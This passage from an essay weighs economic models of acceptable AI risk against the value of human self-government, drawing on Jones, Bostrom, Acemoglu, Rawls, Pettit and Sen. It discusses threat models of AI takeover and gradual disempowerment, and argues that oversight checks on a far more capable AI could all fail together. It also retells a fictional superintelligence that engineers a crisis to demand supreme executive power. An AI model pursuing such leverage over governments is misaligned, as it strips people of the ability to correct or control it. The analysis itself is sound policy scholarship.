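| 10% growth, half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth adds little to the acceptable risk, while halving the death rate adds more than 20 percentage points. Well-being in any one year has an upper limit, so extra consumption can raise it only so far, while extra years of life keep adding to the total. The model discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, and half of that reflects the chance of dying. Halving the death rate therefore lowers the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes a long series of equally good years worth a third more. That gain is just enough to justify a 25 per cent chance of losing everything.

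In the model, halving the death rate at every age would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, far beyond what medical trials of AI have shown. If AI instead cut the death rate by a tenth, the acceptable risk would be about 10 per cent rather than 29 per cent, assuming 10 per cent growth and risk aversion of 2.

The calculation should also count only the medical gains that require the dangerous kind of AI. AI-supported breast screening, for example, does not require risking extinction, but a cure for ageing might.

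### From extinction to loss of control

People could lose control of AI and survive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to this case by modelling irreversible AI takeovers. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to lead people to give up much of their power voluntarily. The takeover would then be permanent because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's.

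Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If that risk could not be eliminated, the planner might prefer not to develop the AI at all. As in Jones's model, this conclusion may not hold if well-being can rise without limit.

A simple extension of Jones's model covers loss of control. It is new here, and Jones has not published or endorsed it. Let U₀ be well-being now, U₁ well-being with AI's gains and control intact, and U_d well-being after people lose control. If the chance of losing control is *p*, the gamble is just worth taking when

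(1 − *p*)U₁ + *p*U_d = U₀,

which gives

*p* = (U₁ − U₀)/(U₁ − U_d).

With well-being equal to 7 − 1/*c*, U₀ is 6. If AI raises consumption tenfold, U₁ is 6.9. If losing control is as bad as extinction, U_d is 0 and the highest acceptable chance is 0.9/6.9, or 13 per cent. If life without control is half as good as life now, U_d is 3 and the highest acceptable chance is 0.9/3.9, or 23 per cent. The table adds smaller gains, including those in Korinek and colleagues' substantial and extreme scenarios, assuming consumption rises as much as GDP.

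| Permanent rise in consumption | U_d = 0 (as bad as extinction) | U_d = 3 (half as good as now) | U_d = 5 (slightly worse than now) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% (substantial scenario) | 1.3% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 32.4% (extreme scenario) | 3.9% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Tenfold | 13% | 23% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 14% | 25% | 50% |

If U_d is 6 or more, the gamble is worth taking at any risk, because even the bad outcome is no worse than the present. For large gains, the dispute is mostly about U_d, because raising U_d from 0 to 5 more than triples the acceptable risk, while going from tenfold to unlimited consumption hardly changes it.

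These chances are somewhat too high because they are calculated as if consumption would not grow without AI. Suppose instead that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year with or without AI, and that AI adds a single tenfold jump. With Jones's 2 per cent discount rate, the acceptable chance then falls from 13 to about 6 per cent when U_d is 0, and from 23 to about 11 per cent when U_d is 3.

In this model, a U_d of 3 is equivalent to living on a quarter of today's average US consumption, or about $10,000 a year. What Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment could be at least that bad. In relative disempowerment, people lose their say but may be richer than today. If they consumed twice as much as now, U_d would be 6.5, and under the formula the gamble would be worth taking at any risk. A loss of control that leaves people richer can count against the gamble only if U_d includes something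 besides consumption, such as the value of self-government.

People can disagree widely about U_d in Growiec and Prettner's best case, where a benevolent AI runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit and people can no longer interfere. Someone who values only the results would put U_d well above 6. Someone who thinks people must be able to correct their rulers might put it below 6, and would also ask how anyone could know in advance that the AI would stay benevolent.

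An acceptable risk may still be well worth reducing. Suppose consumption rises tenfold, U_d is 3 and the chance of losing control is 10 per cent. People could give up two-thirds of this higher consumption to halve that chance and be no worse off, because they would still have more than three times as much as today. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about AI's existential risk and how much spending would reduce it. The best level of spending averaged 8 per cent of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little.

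### When waiting is worth more than acting

The formula also assumes that a loss of control is permanent. If people regained control after 20 years and life returned to its present level, the acceptable chance of losing control in the tenfold case with a U_d of 3 would rise from 23 to about 40 per cent, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. Irreversibility makes the same mistake much more harmful, and it gives people a reason to wait if they can learn something in the meantime.

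Suppose a country could hand its benefits system to an AI that it could not remove later. There is a 90 per cent chance that the AI is safe and brings gains worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance that it causes losses worth 400. Adopting it now is worth 50 on average, so the plan would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But suppose five years of testing would show whether the AI is safe, and the delay would lose a fifth of the gains. The country would then adopt the AI only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 80, or 72, on average.

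The difference of 22 is the quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open while learning more. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), who considered in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* whether to develop land that nobody could restore afterwards. They concluded that irreversible damage under uncertainty generally calls for some restriction, even if people do not dislike risk.

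The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that delay gains nothing if nobody learns from it. If the country knew no more after five years, it would have lost a fifth of the expected gains for nothing. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a government studies climate change while the planet warms. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the quasi-option value was real but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count the benefits to other countries.

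The country could also make the decision reversible by keeping enough trained caseworkers to remove an unsafe AI. If this limited the losses to 30, adopting at once would be worth 87, compared with 72 for waiting. Keeping the caseworkers would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than 15.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

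In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 40 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 3 per cent.

A technology that improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, should take about 40 years to reach every sector. One that improves by 3.8 per cent should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should start to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but after 40 years it should be in under a third of sectors, compared with over three-quarters for the slower one.

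Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this result. First, they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster progress would make a disaster worse. Second, when the gains keep growing for a long time, losing the first few years of them matters less. The result reverses for sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. They also find that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage.

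These examples are not a sound basis for setting a timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent by taking AI experts' median survey estimate of existential risk, about 10 per cent, and doubling it to include lesser harms. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replaces that last assumption with one in which regulators discover harms only by watching AI in real use. Few people could have predicted from a laboratory test, for example, how a benefits system would treat claimants with two part-time jobs. Under this assumption, faster adoption reveals harms sooner, which generally favours moving faster. The case for speed is stronger still if society can withdraw the technology afterwards.

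Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. This works only if the regulator acts on the results. The agency behind Robodebt also ran pilots, but expanded the scheme despite their poor results.

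Gans's argument is strongest for mistakes that a small trial can reveal and an agency can still correct. Gradual loss of control is harder to learn about this way. A trial in one office cannot show what happens when every office has lost its experts, and after a whole country has tried it, there may be no experts left to reverse the decision.

### What delay costs

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case against long delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and about 170,000 people die every day while society waits. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

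The simplest version of the argument considers only how long people alive today can expect to live. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The gamble therefore lengthens life on average at any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

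A better question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's basic timing formula gives these answers:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years | Wait 4 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

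Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying during that year. Waiting does little to reduce the risk if safety work is very slow, while a short wait achieves most of the possible reduction if the work is very fast.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly towards that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, require oppressive enforcement, or become a permanent ban.

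Two of the assumptions make waiting look much more harmful than it is. First, the formula spreads deaths evenly, so that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With that rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year is around ten years, rather than the formula's eight months.

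Second, the 97 per cent limit comes mostly from valuing a year of life centuries from now as much as a year today. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom uses in some of the later models, the limit falls to 44 per cent. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom concedes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

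Even so, delay does harm. If AI could prevent one death in a hundred, a year's delay would mean more than 600,000 deaths that could have been prevented. That is a reason to speed up medical AI, including systems that pose no threat to human control. It is a reason to rush to superintelligence only if safer systems cannot produce cures on that scale.

Bostrom also suggests that people might tolerate an even higher chance of AI with the wrong goals, perhaps up to 100 per cent, because such AI might not kill everyone. This assumes that the survivors' lives would be good enough, which is the same point disputed in the debate about U_d.

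### Can these numbers guide a decision?

Jones describes the 1 and 2 per cent risk rates as "completely made up", yet with logarithmic utility, doubling the rate changes the best decision from 40 years of rapid growth to none. In Stanford GSB Insights' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The models are more useful for identifying which disagreements affect the decision. Two people who put the yearly risk at 3 and 10 per cent should both reject an AI that brings 10 per cent growth, but two who put it at 1 and 2 per cent may have to settle their disagreement before they can decide.

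The probability of losing control is unclear in meaning because, unlike extinction, loss of control can be partial or reversible. A country might lose control of its benefits system, keep control of its army and recover part of what it lost. A single value of *p* doesn't capture these differences. Separate estimates for each system would be more useful, and an agency could partly check them by testing whether its staff could still do their jobs without AI.

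The gains and dangers are also likely to arrive together, since AI able to transform the economy would be harder to control than AI that drafts letters. Comparing the most powerful system with no AI at all can therefore mislead. Suppose a weaker system would bring 5 per cent growth with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and a stronger one 10 per cent growth with a risk of 1.5 per cent. Compared with no AI, the stronger system passes Jones's test, because its ratio of growth to risk is 6.7. But compared with the weaker system, it adds 5 points of growth for 1.4 points of risk. That ratio is only 3.6, which fails the test, so the society should choose the weaker system.

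Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does so, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 per cent with risk aversion of 2, because extinction would destroy more of value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent. This is because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives make the population grow faster permanently, and total welfare includes everyone in it. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is less convincing to anyone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself.

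Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations. Haggstrom objects strongly to this in *Full speed ahead!*, and also argues that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. But caution can be justified without concern for distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes, and that an exclusive focus on the far future would demand extreme sacrifices from people today.

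Poorer people also have more reason to accept the risk. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would accept a 26 per cent chance of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6 per cent. Bostrom similarly expects old, sick and poor people to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

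That difference would disappear if poor people did not share in the gains. Someone whose consumption stayed the same would have no reason to accept any risk, however fast GDP grew. The formula is also unreliable for very poor people. It values life at zero for someone who consumes about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average, and below zero for anyone who consumes less. Billions of people live on less than that, and they plainly value their lives.

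Everyone would face the same loss of control, so people cannot each choose their own level of risk. Haggstrom thinks developers should get consent from a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. No institution could hold such a vote today, and a majority might still impose the risk on people who would get none of the gains.

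## Can wealth replace knowledge and self-government?

Any calculation of acceptable risk has to measure wealth and self-government on the same scale, but it isn't obvious that they can be compared this way. Environmental economists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Some think a country can use up its oil and forests as long as it builds enough factories and schools in their place, while others think nothing can replace certain natural stocks. Their arguments apply fairly well to lost knowledge but less well to lost self-government, which people may value even when it adds nothing to output.

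### Weak and strong sustainability

*An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (Solow, 1992) gives the best-known defence of replacing lost resources with other forms of wealth. The economist Robert Solow argued that a country must preserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being" rather than any particular resource. In his view, because people value most natural resources for what they do, a generation that burns oil does its successors no wrong if it leaves them enough machinery, skill and technology to live equally well. Economists call this position weak sustainability. The economist John Hartwick turned it into a rule under which a country that uses up $10 billion worth of oil must add at least $10 billion to its other capital.

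Supporters of strong sustainability, such as the economist Herman Daly, reply that some natural stocks have no substitute. More fishing boats do not help once the fish are gone, so a country must protect the fish separately.

Solow made an exception for unique places such as Yosemite, and he acknowledged that his argument assumed any resource production requires can be replaced. Otherwise, the economy would be like a watch that can be wound only once.

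In *Some Truths Don't Matter*, DesRoches (2019) tests four arguments for strong sustainability and rejects three. One rejected argument is that machines cannot replace nature because people make machines from natural materials. DesRoches answers that this doesn't show how much nature an economy needs, and a very small amount might be enough. The argument that AI's gains depend on people who can check the systems has the same gap. The gains may well require such people, but a few hundred might be enough.

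The argument DesRoches accepts is about critical natural capital, the conditions people need to stay alive, such as oxygen. This argument makes strong sustainability probably true, but DesRoches thinks that makes little difference to policy. Production requires living people, so even an economist who thinks natural capital is replaceable would protect the oxygen.

The same reasoning settles part of the dispute about AI. If AI's gains depend on people who can correct its mistakes, even someone who cares only about the gains has a reason to keep those people. The disagreement returns if AI no longer needs human correction, because protecting people's capacity to govern it would then add nothing to output. Only those who value self-government for itself would still have a reason to protect that capacity.

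### Where the comparison with nature fails

In the environmental debate, knowledge is usually the replacement for natural resources. Solow lists technology, education and skills among the things one generation can leave to the next instead of oil. A country that loses skills therefore loses part of what it would use to make up for its other losses.

Skill, unlike a forest, shrinks when people stop using it. A government can protect a forest by keeping loggers out, but to protect skill it must pay people to practise every year on work that AI could do faster. Losing skill also makes the loss harder to measure. A country can still count its remaining trees, but a ministry without competent reviewers may not know how many errors it misses.

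Governing capacity also depends on how much power others have, so it can shrink in a way that a forest can't. If an AI supplier becomes too important to fine, the government loses some of its capacity even though its officials know as much as before.

The comparison works best for knowledge that people want only for its results. A reliable AI could replace much of a doctor's knowledge of antibiotics, for example, without loss to the patient. An AI could also replace the results of self-government by making good decisions on citizens' behalf, but the citizens would not be governing themselves.

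### How much more wealth would people need?

A standard economic formula shows what is at stake. Let *C* be consumption and *G* governing capacity, both starting at 1 and equally important to well-being, *W*:

*W* = (½*C*^ρ + ½*G*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily consumption makes up for lost governing capacity. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *W* = √(*CG*).

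Suppose governing capacity halves. With σ at 2, well-being returns to its old level when ½√*C* + ½√0.5 = 1, so consumption must rise by 67%. With σ at 1, *C* × 0.5 must equal 1, so consumption must double. With σ at 0.5, the condition is ½/*C* + ½/0.5 = 1. The second term already equals 1, so ½/*C* would have to be zero, which is impossible for any finite amount of consumption.

| Governing capacity left | Consumption needed, σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
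|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.13 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2.00 | No amount |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4.00 | No amount |
| 0% | 4.00 | No amount | No amount |

The elasticity, σ, hardly matters for small losses. If consumption rose by 32 per cent, as GDP does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, people could lose 28 per cent of their governing capacity and be no worse off with σ at 2, or 20 per cent with σ at 0.5. If consumption rose tenfold, they could lose all of that capacity with σ at 2 but only 47 per cent with σ at 0.5. People who disagree about whether wealth can replace self-government may therefore agree about modest uses of AI but not about superintelligence.

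The result also depends on the equal weights. If governing capacity had a weight of only 20 per cent, a one-third rise in consumption would make up for losing half of it, even with σ at 0.5. No rise in consumption could make up for losing four-fifths or more.

Nobody has measured σ or the weights for self-government, and governing capacity has no natural unit. An agency that can check half as many decisions as before may have kept much more or much less than half its ability to govern. Readers can use the formula to work out what a belief about substitution implies, but not to test whether the belief is correct.

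### Why a kind master is still a master

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls ranked basic liberties, such as voting and free speech, above economic gain. He wrote that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice" that even the welfare of the whole society cannot override. Under this rule, a government may limit a basic liberty only to protect liberty, so it could not take away people's votes in return for doubling their incomes. Rawls argued that people would choose this rule if they did not know their place in society, because they would not risk letting others trade away their freedom.

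As an exception, Rawls allowed these liberties to be restricted in societies too poor for people to use them effectively, but only if the restriction helped create conditions in which they could. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that people might reasonably want to keep the option of giving up some political rights for a large rise in living standards. Hart's objection is most convincing when people could take the rights back later, which is doubtful if AI has left them unable to govern.

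Rawls's rule is also easier to apply to a coup than to AI, because with AI people could keep every vote while their representatives lost the ability to understand or change what the government's AI systems did. Rawls did require that citizens have a fair chance to influence politics whatever their wealth. But that requirement concerns how citizens share influence, so it could be met even if they all had hardly any.

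The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom addresses this problem more directly, and *Digital Domination* (2025) applies it to AI. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. In Prospect's *Just freedom*, he explains that people under someone else's power are not free, even if that person is "really nice" to them. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders at any time.

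By this standard, a benefits system that treated every claimant well would still dominate them if they could not challenge it and its operator could change the rules at will. Pettit does not object to delegation itself, because a state can use its power without dominating citizens if they share control over it as equals. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) also treats domination as a matter of degree, so losing some control makes people less free without making them slaves.

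It is less clear that software can be a master. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit's paper answers, argues that people's real objection is to being another person's inferior. If so, living under an AI that nobody controlled might be more like living in a harsh climate than under a tyrant. But a minister or a company will often control the AI, and then Kolodny's objection applies to them.

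Carvalho uses an episode of the television series *Love, Death & Robots* to make a similar point. A laboratory accident creates a superintelligent yogurt, which offers the US government a plan to pay off the national debt within a year. It warns that the global economy will collapse unless the government follows the plan exactly. The government does not, and the economy collapses. The yogurt, which had expected the government to fail, then demands supreme executive power in return for a rescue plan. Carvalho takes the yogurt to represent the human elite that AI could make powerful, though most viewers would take it to represent AI itself.

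At first the yogurt is only an adviser, and the government could refuse its plan. Once the plan is under way, however, the government cannot safely change a step it does not understand. It still has legal authority but can no longer use it in practice. This could happen even with an honest adviser and an excellent plan. A government can reduce the danger by asking for plans it can abandon at any stage, even if they achieve less.

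The economist Amartya Sen judges how well people are doing by their capabilities, what they are actually able to do and be. In his example, someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but the person fasting could have eaten. Similarly, two ministries might make identical decisions with the same AI, but if only one could work without it, that ministry has a capability the other lacks. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) uses Sen's approach to analyse AI and treats domination as the opposite of assistance, since it turns people into instruments of someone else's goals. Its analysis of domination focuses mainly on whether the influence is legitimate, so sharing the profits more fairly would not remove the problem.

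Sen also gives a practical reason to value self-government. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he observed that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Close to 30 million people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961, while officials reported false harvest figures and no free press or opposition could contradict them. Self-government can thus protect the things that wealth is meant to buy. The economists Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. This suggests that countries need not choose between wealth and self-government, although the evidence comes from economies that needed their citizens' work.

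### The case for accepting the exchange

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a powerful case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He points out that if US growth had been one percentage point lower each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were that year. He also thinks the well-being of people in the distant future should count almost as much as the well-being of people today. On that view, small differences in growth matter more than almost anything else because they compound over generations.

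If AI halves governing capacity once and raises growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the formula above implies that the extra consumption makes up for the loss after about 71 years when σ is 1, and after about 38 years when σ is 2. People are better off from then on. Anyone who rejects this trade-off must therefore argue that σ is below 1, that governing capacity will keep falling, or that the extra growth will not last.

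Cowen gives some support to the last of these arguments. He wants the highest growth a society can sustain, asks what would make civilisation more stable, and insists that growth must respect nearly absolute human rights. An economy in which nobody can correct a serious error may not meet his requirement of stability. His case supports AI that keeps producing growth, but it is much weaker for AI that brings twenty good years followed by a crisis nobody can fix.

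Poverty makes the case for growth more urgent. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. About 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, mostly from causes that medicine can prevent or treat. China has lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty since the late 1970s without ever holding free national elections. Sen valued political freedom highly, but he questioned Rawls's strict ranking because he found it hard to see why a person's economic needs should always come second when they are a matter of life and death.

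A parent whose child is dying of malaria has good reason to care more about treatment than about whether officials can explain an algorithm. But people rarely have to choose between treatment and self-government, since vaccines, bed nets and AI that helps nurses diagnose patients do not require anyone to give up control of the government.

People also often give up influence for comfort, as when employees accept a manager's orders in return for a salary. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, estimated how much money would persuade people to give up free elections. They surveyed eight countries, with about 2,000 respondents in most of them, and asked each person to choose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed in income, safety, elections and other features. The table shows the rise in personal income for which the median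 respondent would give up elections.

| Country | Rise needed, as a share of national average income |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% |
| United States | 119% |
| Mexico | 90% |
| South Africa | 80% |
| Philippines | 67% |
| India | 46% |
| Singapore | 41% |
| China | 27% |

These figures count strongly against the claim that everyone considers self-government priceless, but they also suggest that the price is high in some countries. If everyone's income rose by 32 per cent of the national average, the increase would satisfy the median respondent only in China. The price also rises with income, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people while elections matter just as much. If AI made people richer, they would want more money to give up the control they had left.

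The choices were hypothetical, and some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to praise elections. Elections are also only part of governing capacity, and people seem to value the other parts less. *The value of liberal democracy* (Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in six European countries and Israel. Most respondents would give up free elections only if their income more than doubled, but in most countries they would give up the freedom to demonstrate for a rise of about 30 per cent. The estimate for elections is rough because the highest income on offer was only 1.25 times the national average.

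Ferrer and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept losing such protections one at a time. Governing capacity is likely to disappear piece by piece too. An agency might first stop publishing its rules, then cut its appeals staff, then stop training replacements. Citizens might accept each step in return for faster service but refuse all three together, so their acceptance of each step is weak evidence that they would accept the result.

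One person's willingness to sell control over their own decisions does not settle whether a country may do the same. An employee who accepts a manager's orders can resign, and the agreement does not bind the neighbours. If most citizens exchanged control of the government for a higher income, they would also give away the share belonging to the minority who refused and to children too young to vote.

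### Would AI govern better than people?

Some people would give up control to AI because they expected it to govern better. Human officials ran Robodebt for years after lawyers had warned them. An AI could read every file, apply the law consistently and refuse bribes, and it would not need to win elections. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts partly because no group of people has shown that it has the necessary knowledge and virtue. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligent AI might appear to have the knowledge, which would weaken Dahl's objection.

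Democracies already give a great deal of power to unelected central banks and courts. If an AI produced lower infant mortality, less crime and fairer benefits than elected ministers did, it might seem perverse to prefer the ministers. Rost considers this argument from results the strongest case for AI government.

The philosopher David Estlund replies that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. A neighbour may know more than you do about raising children but still has no right to raise yours. The AI's defenders therefore need another premise, such as the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Patients accept a surgeon's judgement on roughly this basis. They do not need to understand the surgeon's reasoning, but someone must be able to judge the surgeon's record.

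Rost doubts that people could judge the record of a vastly superior AI. Its policies would change society so much that nobody could say what would have happened without them, and it might also shape the statistics people used to assess it. People could reduce both problems. A country could let AI run services in half its districts, chosen at random, and have an independent office count deaths and successful appeals in all of them. The comparison would work only while some districts still had people who could run the services, and it would miss any harm nobody had thought to measure.

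A central bank's reasoning may be obscure, but legislators can still question its governor, observe the inflation rate and appoint someone else. Each check can work when another fails. Rost argues that the checks on a far more capable AI would fail together, because each depends on people's ability to assess what the AI does.

Suppose each of three checks misses a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, they miss it 20 per cent of the time, or 25 times as often. Adding a fourth check would do little good if it relied on the same AI for information as the other three.

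Rost's conclusion is partly true by definition, since the paper defines a "radical" gap in ability as one where overseers can no longer assess the AI well enough for these checks to work. Rost does not show how capable an AI must be before that happens. The threshold probably differs between tasks, because people can check some results without following the reasoning behind them, as they do with computer-checked proofs. Rost also considers only a single AI. Several systems from different developers might restore some independence if they did not share the same faults.

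Governments can get some of the benefit by letting AI advise but not decide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but not to let it determine the sentence. That distinction matters while judges can reach their own view, but much less if they always agree with the program or, like the government in the yogurt story, cannot safely disagree.

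### Who would enforce the bargain?

Even if only consumption matters, it is unclear who would keep paying for it. Carvalho notes that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because they feared unrest, which threatened their safety and could stop production. If AI did the work and helped the authorities suppress protest, elites would have little to fear from breaking promises to share wealth. A country could then pass the Kaldor-Hicks test while the people who had lost control received nothing.

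Suppose people give up control of the government in return for a promise to double their consumption permanently. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that whoever controls the AI will permanently stop paying, then at a discount rate of 3 per cent the extra consumption is worth about half what it would be if payment were certain. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, it is worth less than a quarter. Losing the capacity to govern would raise that chance, because people would have fewer ways to force whoever controls the AI to keep paying.

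The promise might still be easy to keep. If AI multiplied output by ten and people had previously consumed nearly everything they produced, doubling their consumption would take only about a fifth of the new output. Even moderately generous owners might pay that. But people would then depend on the owners' generosity for their income, as a slave depends on a kind master.

Giving people shares in AI companies instead of a yearly payment would help protect their income, because the owners could not just decide to stop paying. But shareholders would still need courts that can enforce their rights and officials who can tell whether a company has hidden its profits. Wealth therefore cannot fully replace the capacity to govern, because people need some of that capacity to keep what they have been promised.

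### A minimum instead of an infinite price

Hardly anyone believes that control is priceless in the literal sense that no gain could justify losing any of it. Under that view, independent central banks would be unacceptable, and a hospital could not hand over its appointment schedule even to cure cancer. The views of Rawls, Pettit and Sen do not require it either. Rawls protects a list of basic liberties, Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and Sen declines to rank freedoms in a fixed order.

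A weaker claim is that people must keep a minimum of control, and may exchange what they have above it. The formula can include such a minimum, *m*. With σ at 1, well-being becomes √(*C*(*G* − *m*)), so the consumption that makes up for a loss is

*C* = (1 − *m*)/(*G* − *m*).

If the minimum governing capacity, *m*, is 0.3, consumption must rise to 1.2 times its old level to compensate when governing capacity falls to 0.9, to 3.5 times when it falls to 0.5, and to 7 times when it falls to 0.4. At 0.3 or below, no amount of consumption is enough. The required consumption rises steeply well before governing capacity reaches the minimum, so a government that didn't know exactly where the minimum was would have good reason to stay well above it.

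Yao argues that, at a minimum, people must be able to set a system's goals, obtain reasons they can test, challenge decisions, and refuse or redesign the system. They must also take part in the work often enough to learn how to do these things. Yao argues that claimants, caseworkers and the wider public should all have some of these abilities.

For some systems, a government could calculate part of the minimum. The benefits office, for example, needs 1,000 caseworkers to work without AI. If it could make rough emergency payments for two years, it would have to keep at least 250 caseworkers, because each can train three others in that time. This calculation covers only the office's ability to work without AI. Claimants' power to challenge decisions would need a separate standard.

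One objection is that any exact minimum is arbitrary, since 249 caseworkers are hardly worse than 250. Governments face the same problem when they decide how much capital a bank must hold, and they set a figure with a margin of safety. A more serious objection is that almost every use of AI carries some tiny chance of pushing governing capacity below the minimum, so a rule against any such chance would forbid nearly all uses. A workable rule would have to limit the probability, for example to 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and people would again have to compare risks with gains.

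People also need a minimum of food, medicine and shelter. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes that economies aim for enough of each important good, within environmental limits, instead of maximizing growth. That seems sensible for a rich country, which can keep its caseworkers and still feed everyone. A poor country may not be able to afford both. If the only way to save a million children were to hand its health service to an AI it could not control, the idea of a minimum would not by itself show that the country should refuse.

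The minimum can also change. DesRoches stresses that which natural capital is critical depends on the time, the place and the available technology. Likewise, a government might need fewer caseworkers once an AI has worked reliably for twenty years under independent tests. But it should lower the minimum only while it still has people who can judge whether those tests were sound.

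## Could the gains pay to repair the damage?

The gains are probably large enough to pay for most of the repairs, but the people who receive the gains have little reason to spend them that way. Nguyen's model gives a rough estimate of the cost. Keeping evaluation at its starting level would take about 11 per cent of the people in research and education. Research and education make up roughly 9 per cent of US GDP, so the work would cost about 1 per cent of GDP, or $330 billion a year. That is an eighth of what AI adds to GDP in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, but more than three-fifths of what it adds in their modest one. The extra cost would be lower because reviewers and auditors already do part of this work, but a country would also have to pay for repairs other than evaluation, such as training caseworkers.

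### Who receives the gains

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Workers are on course to receive less than half in 2026 as a whole, for the first time since records began in 1929. Corporate profits have reached a record share.

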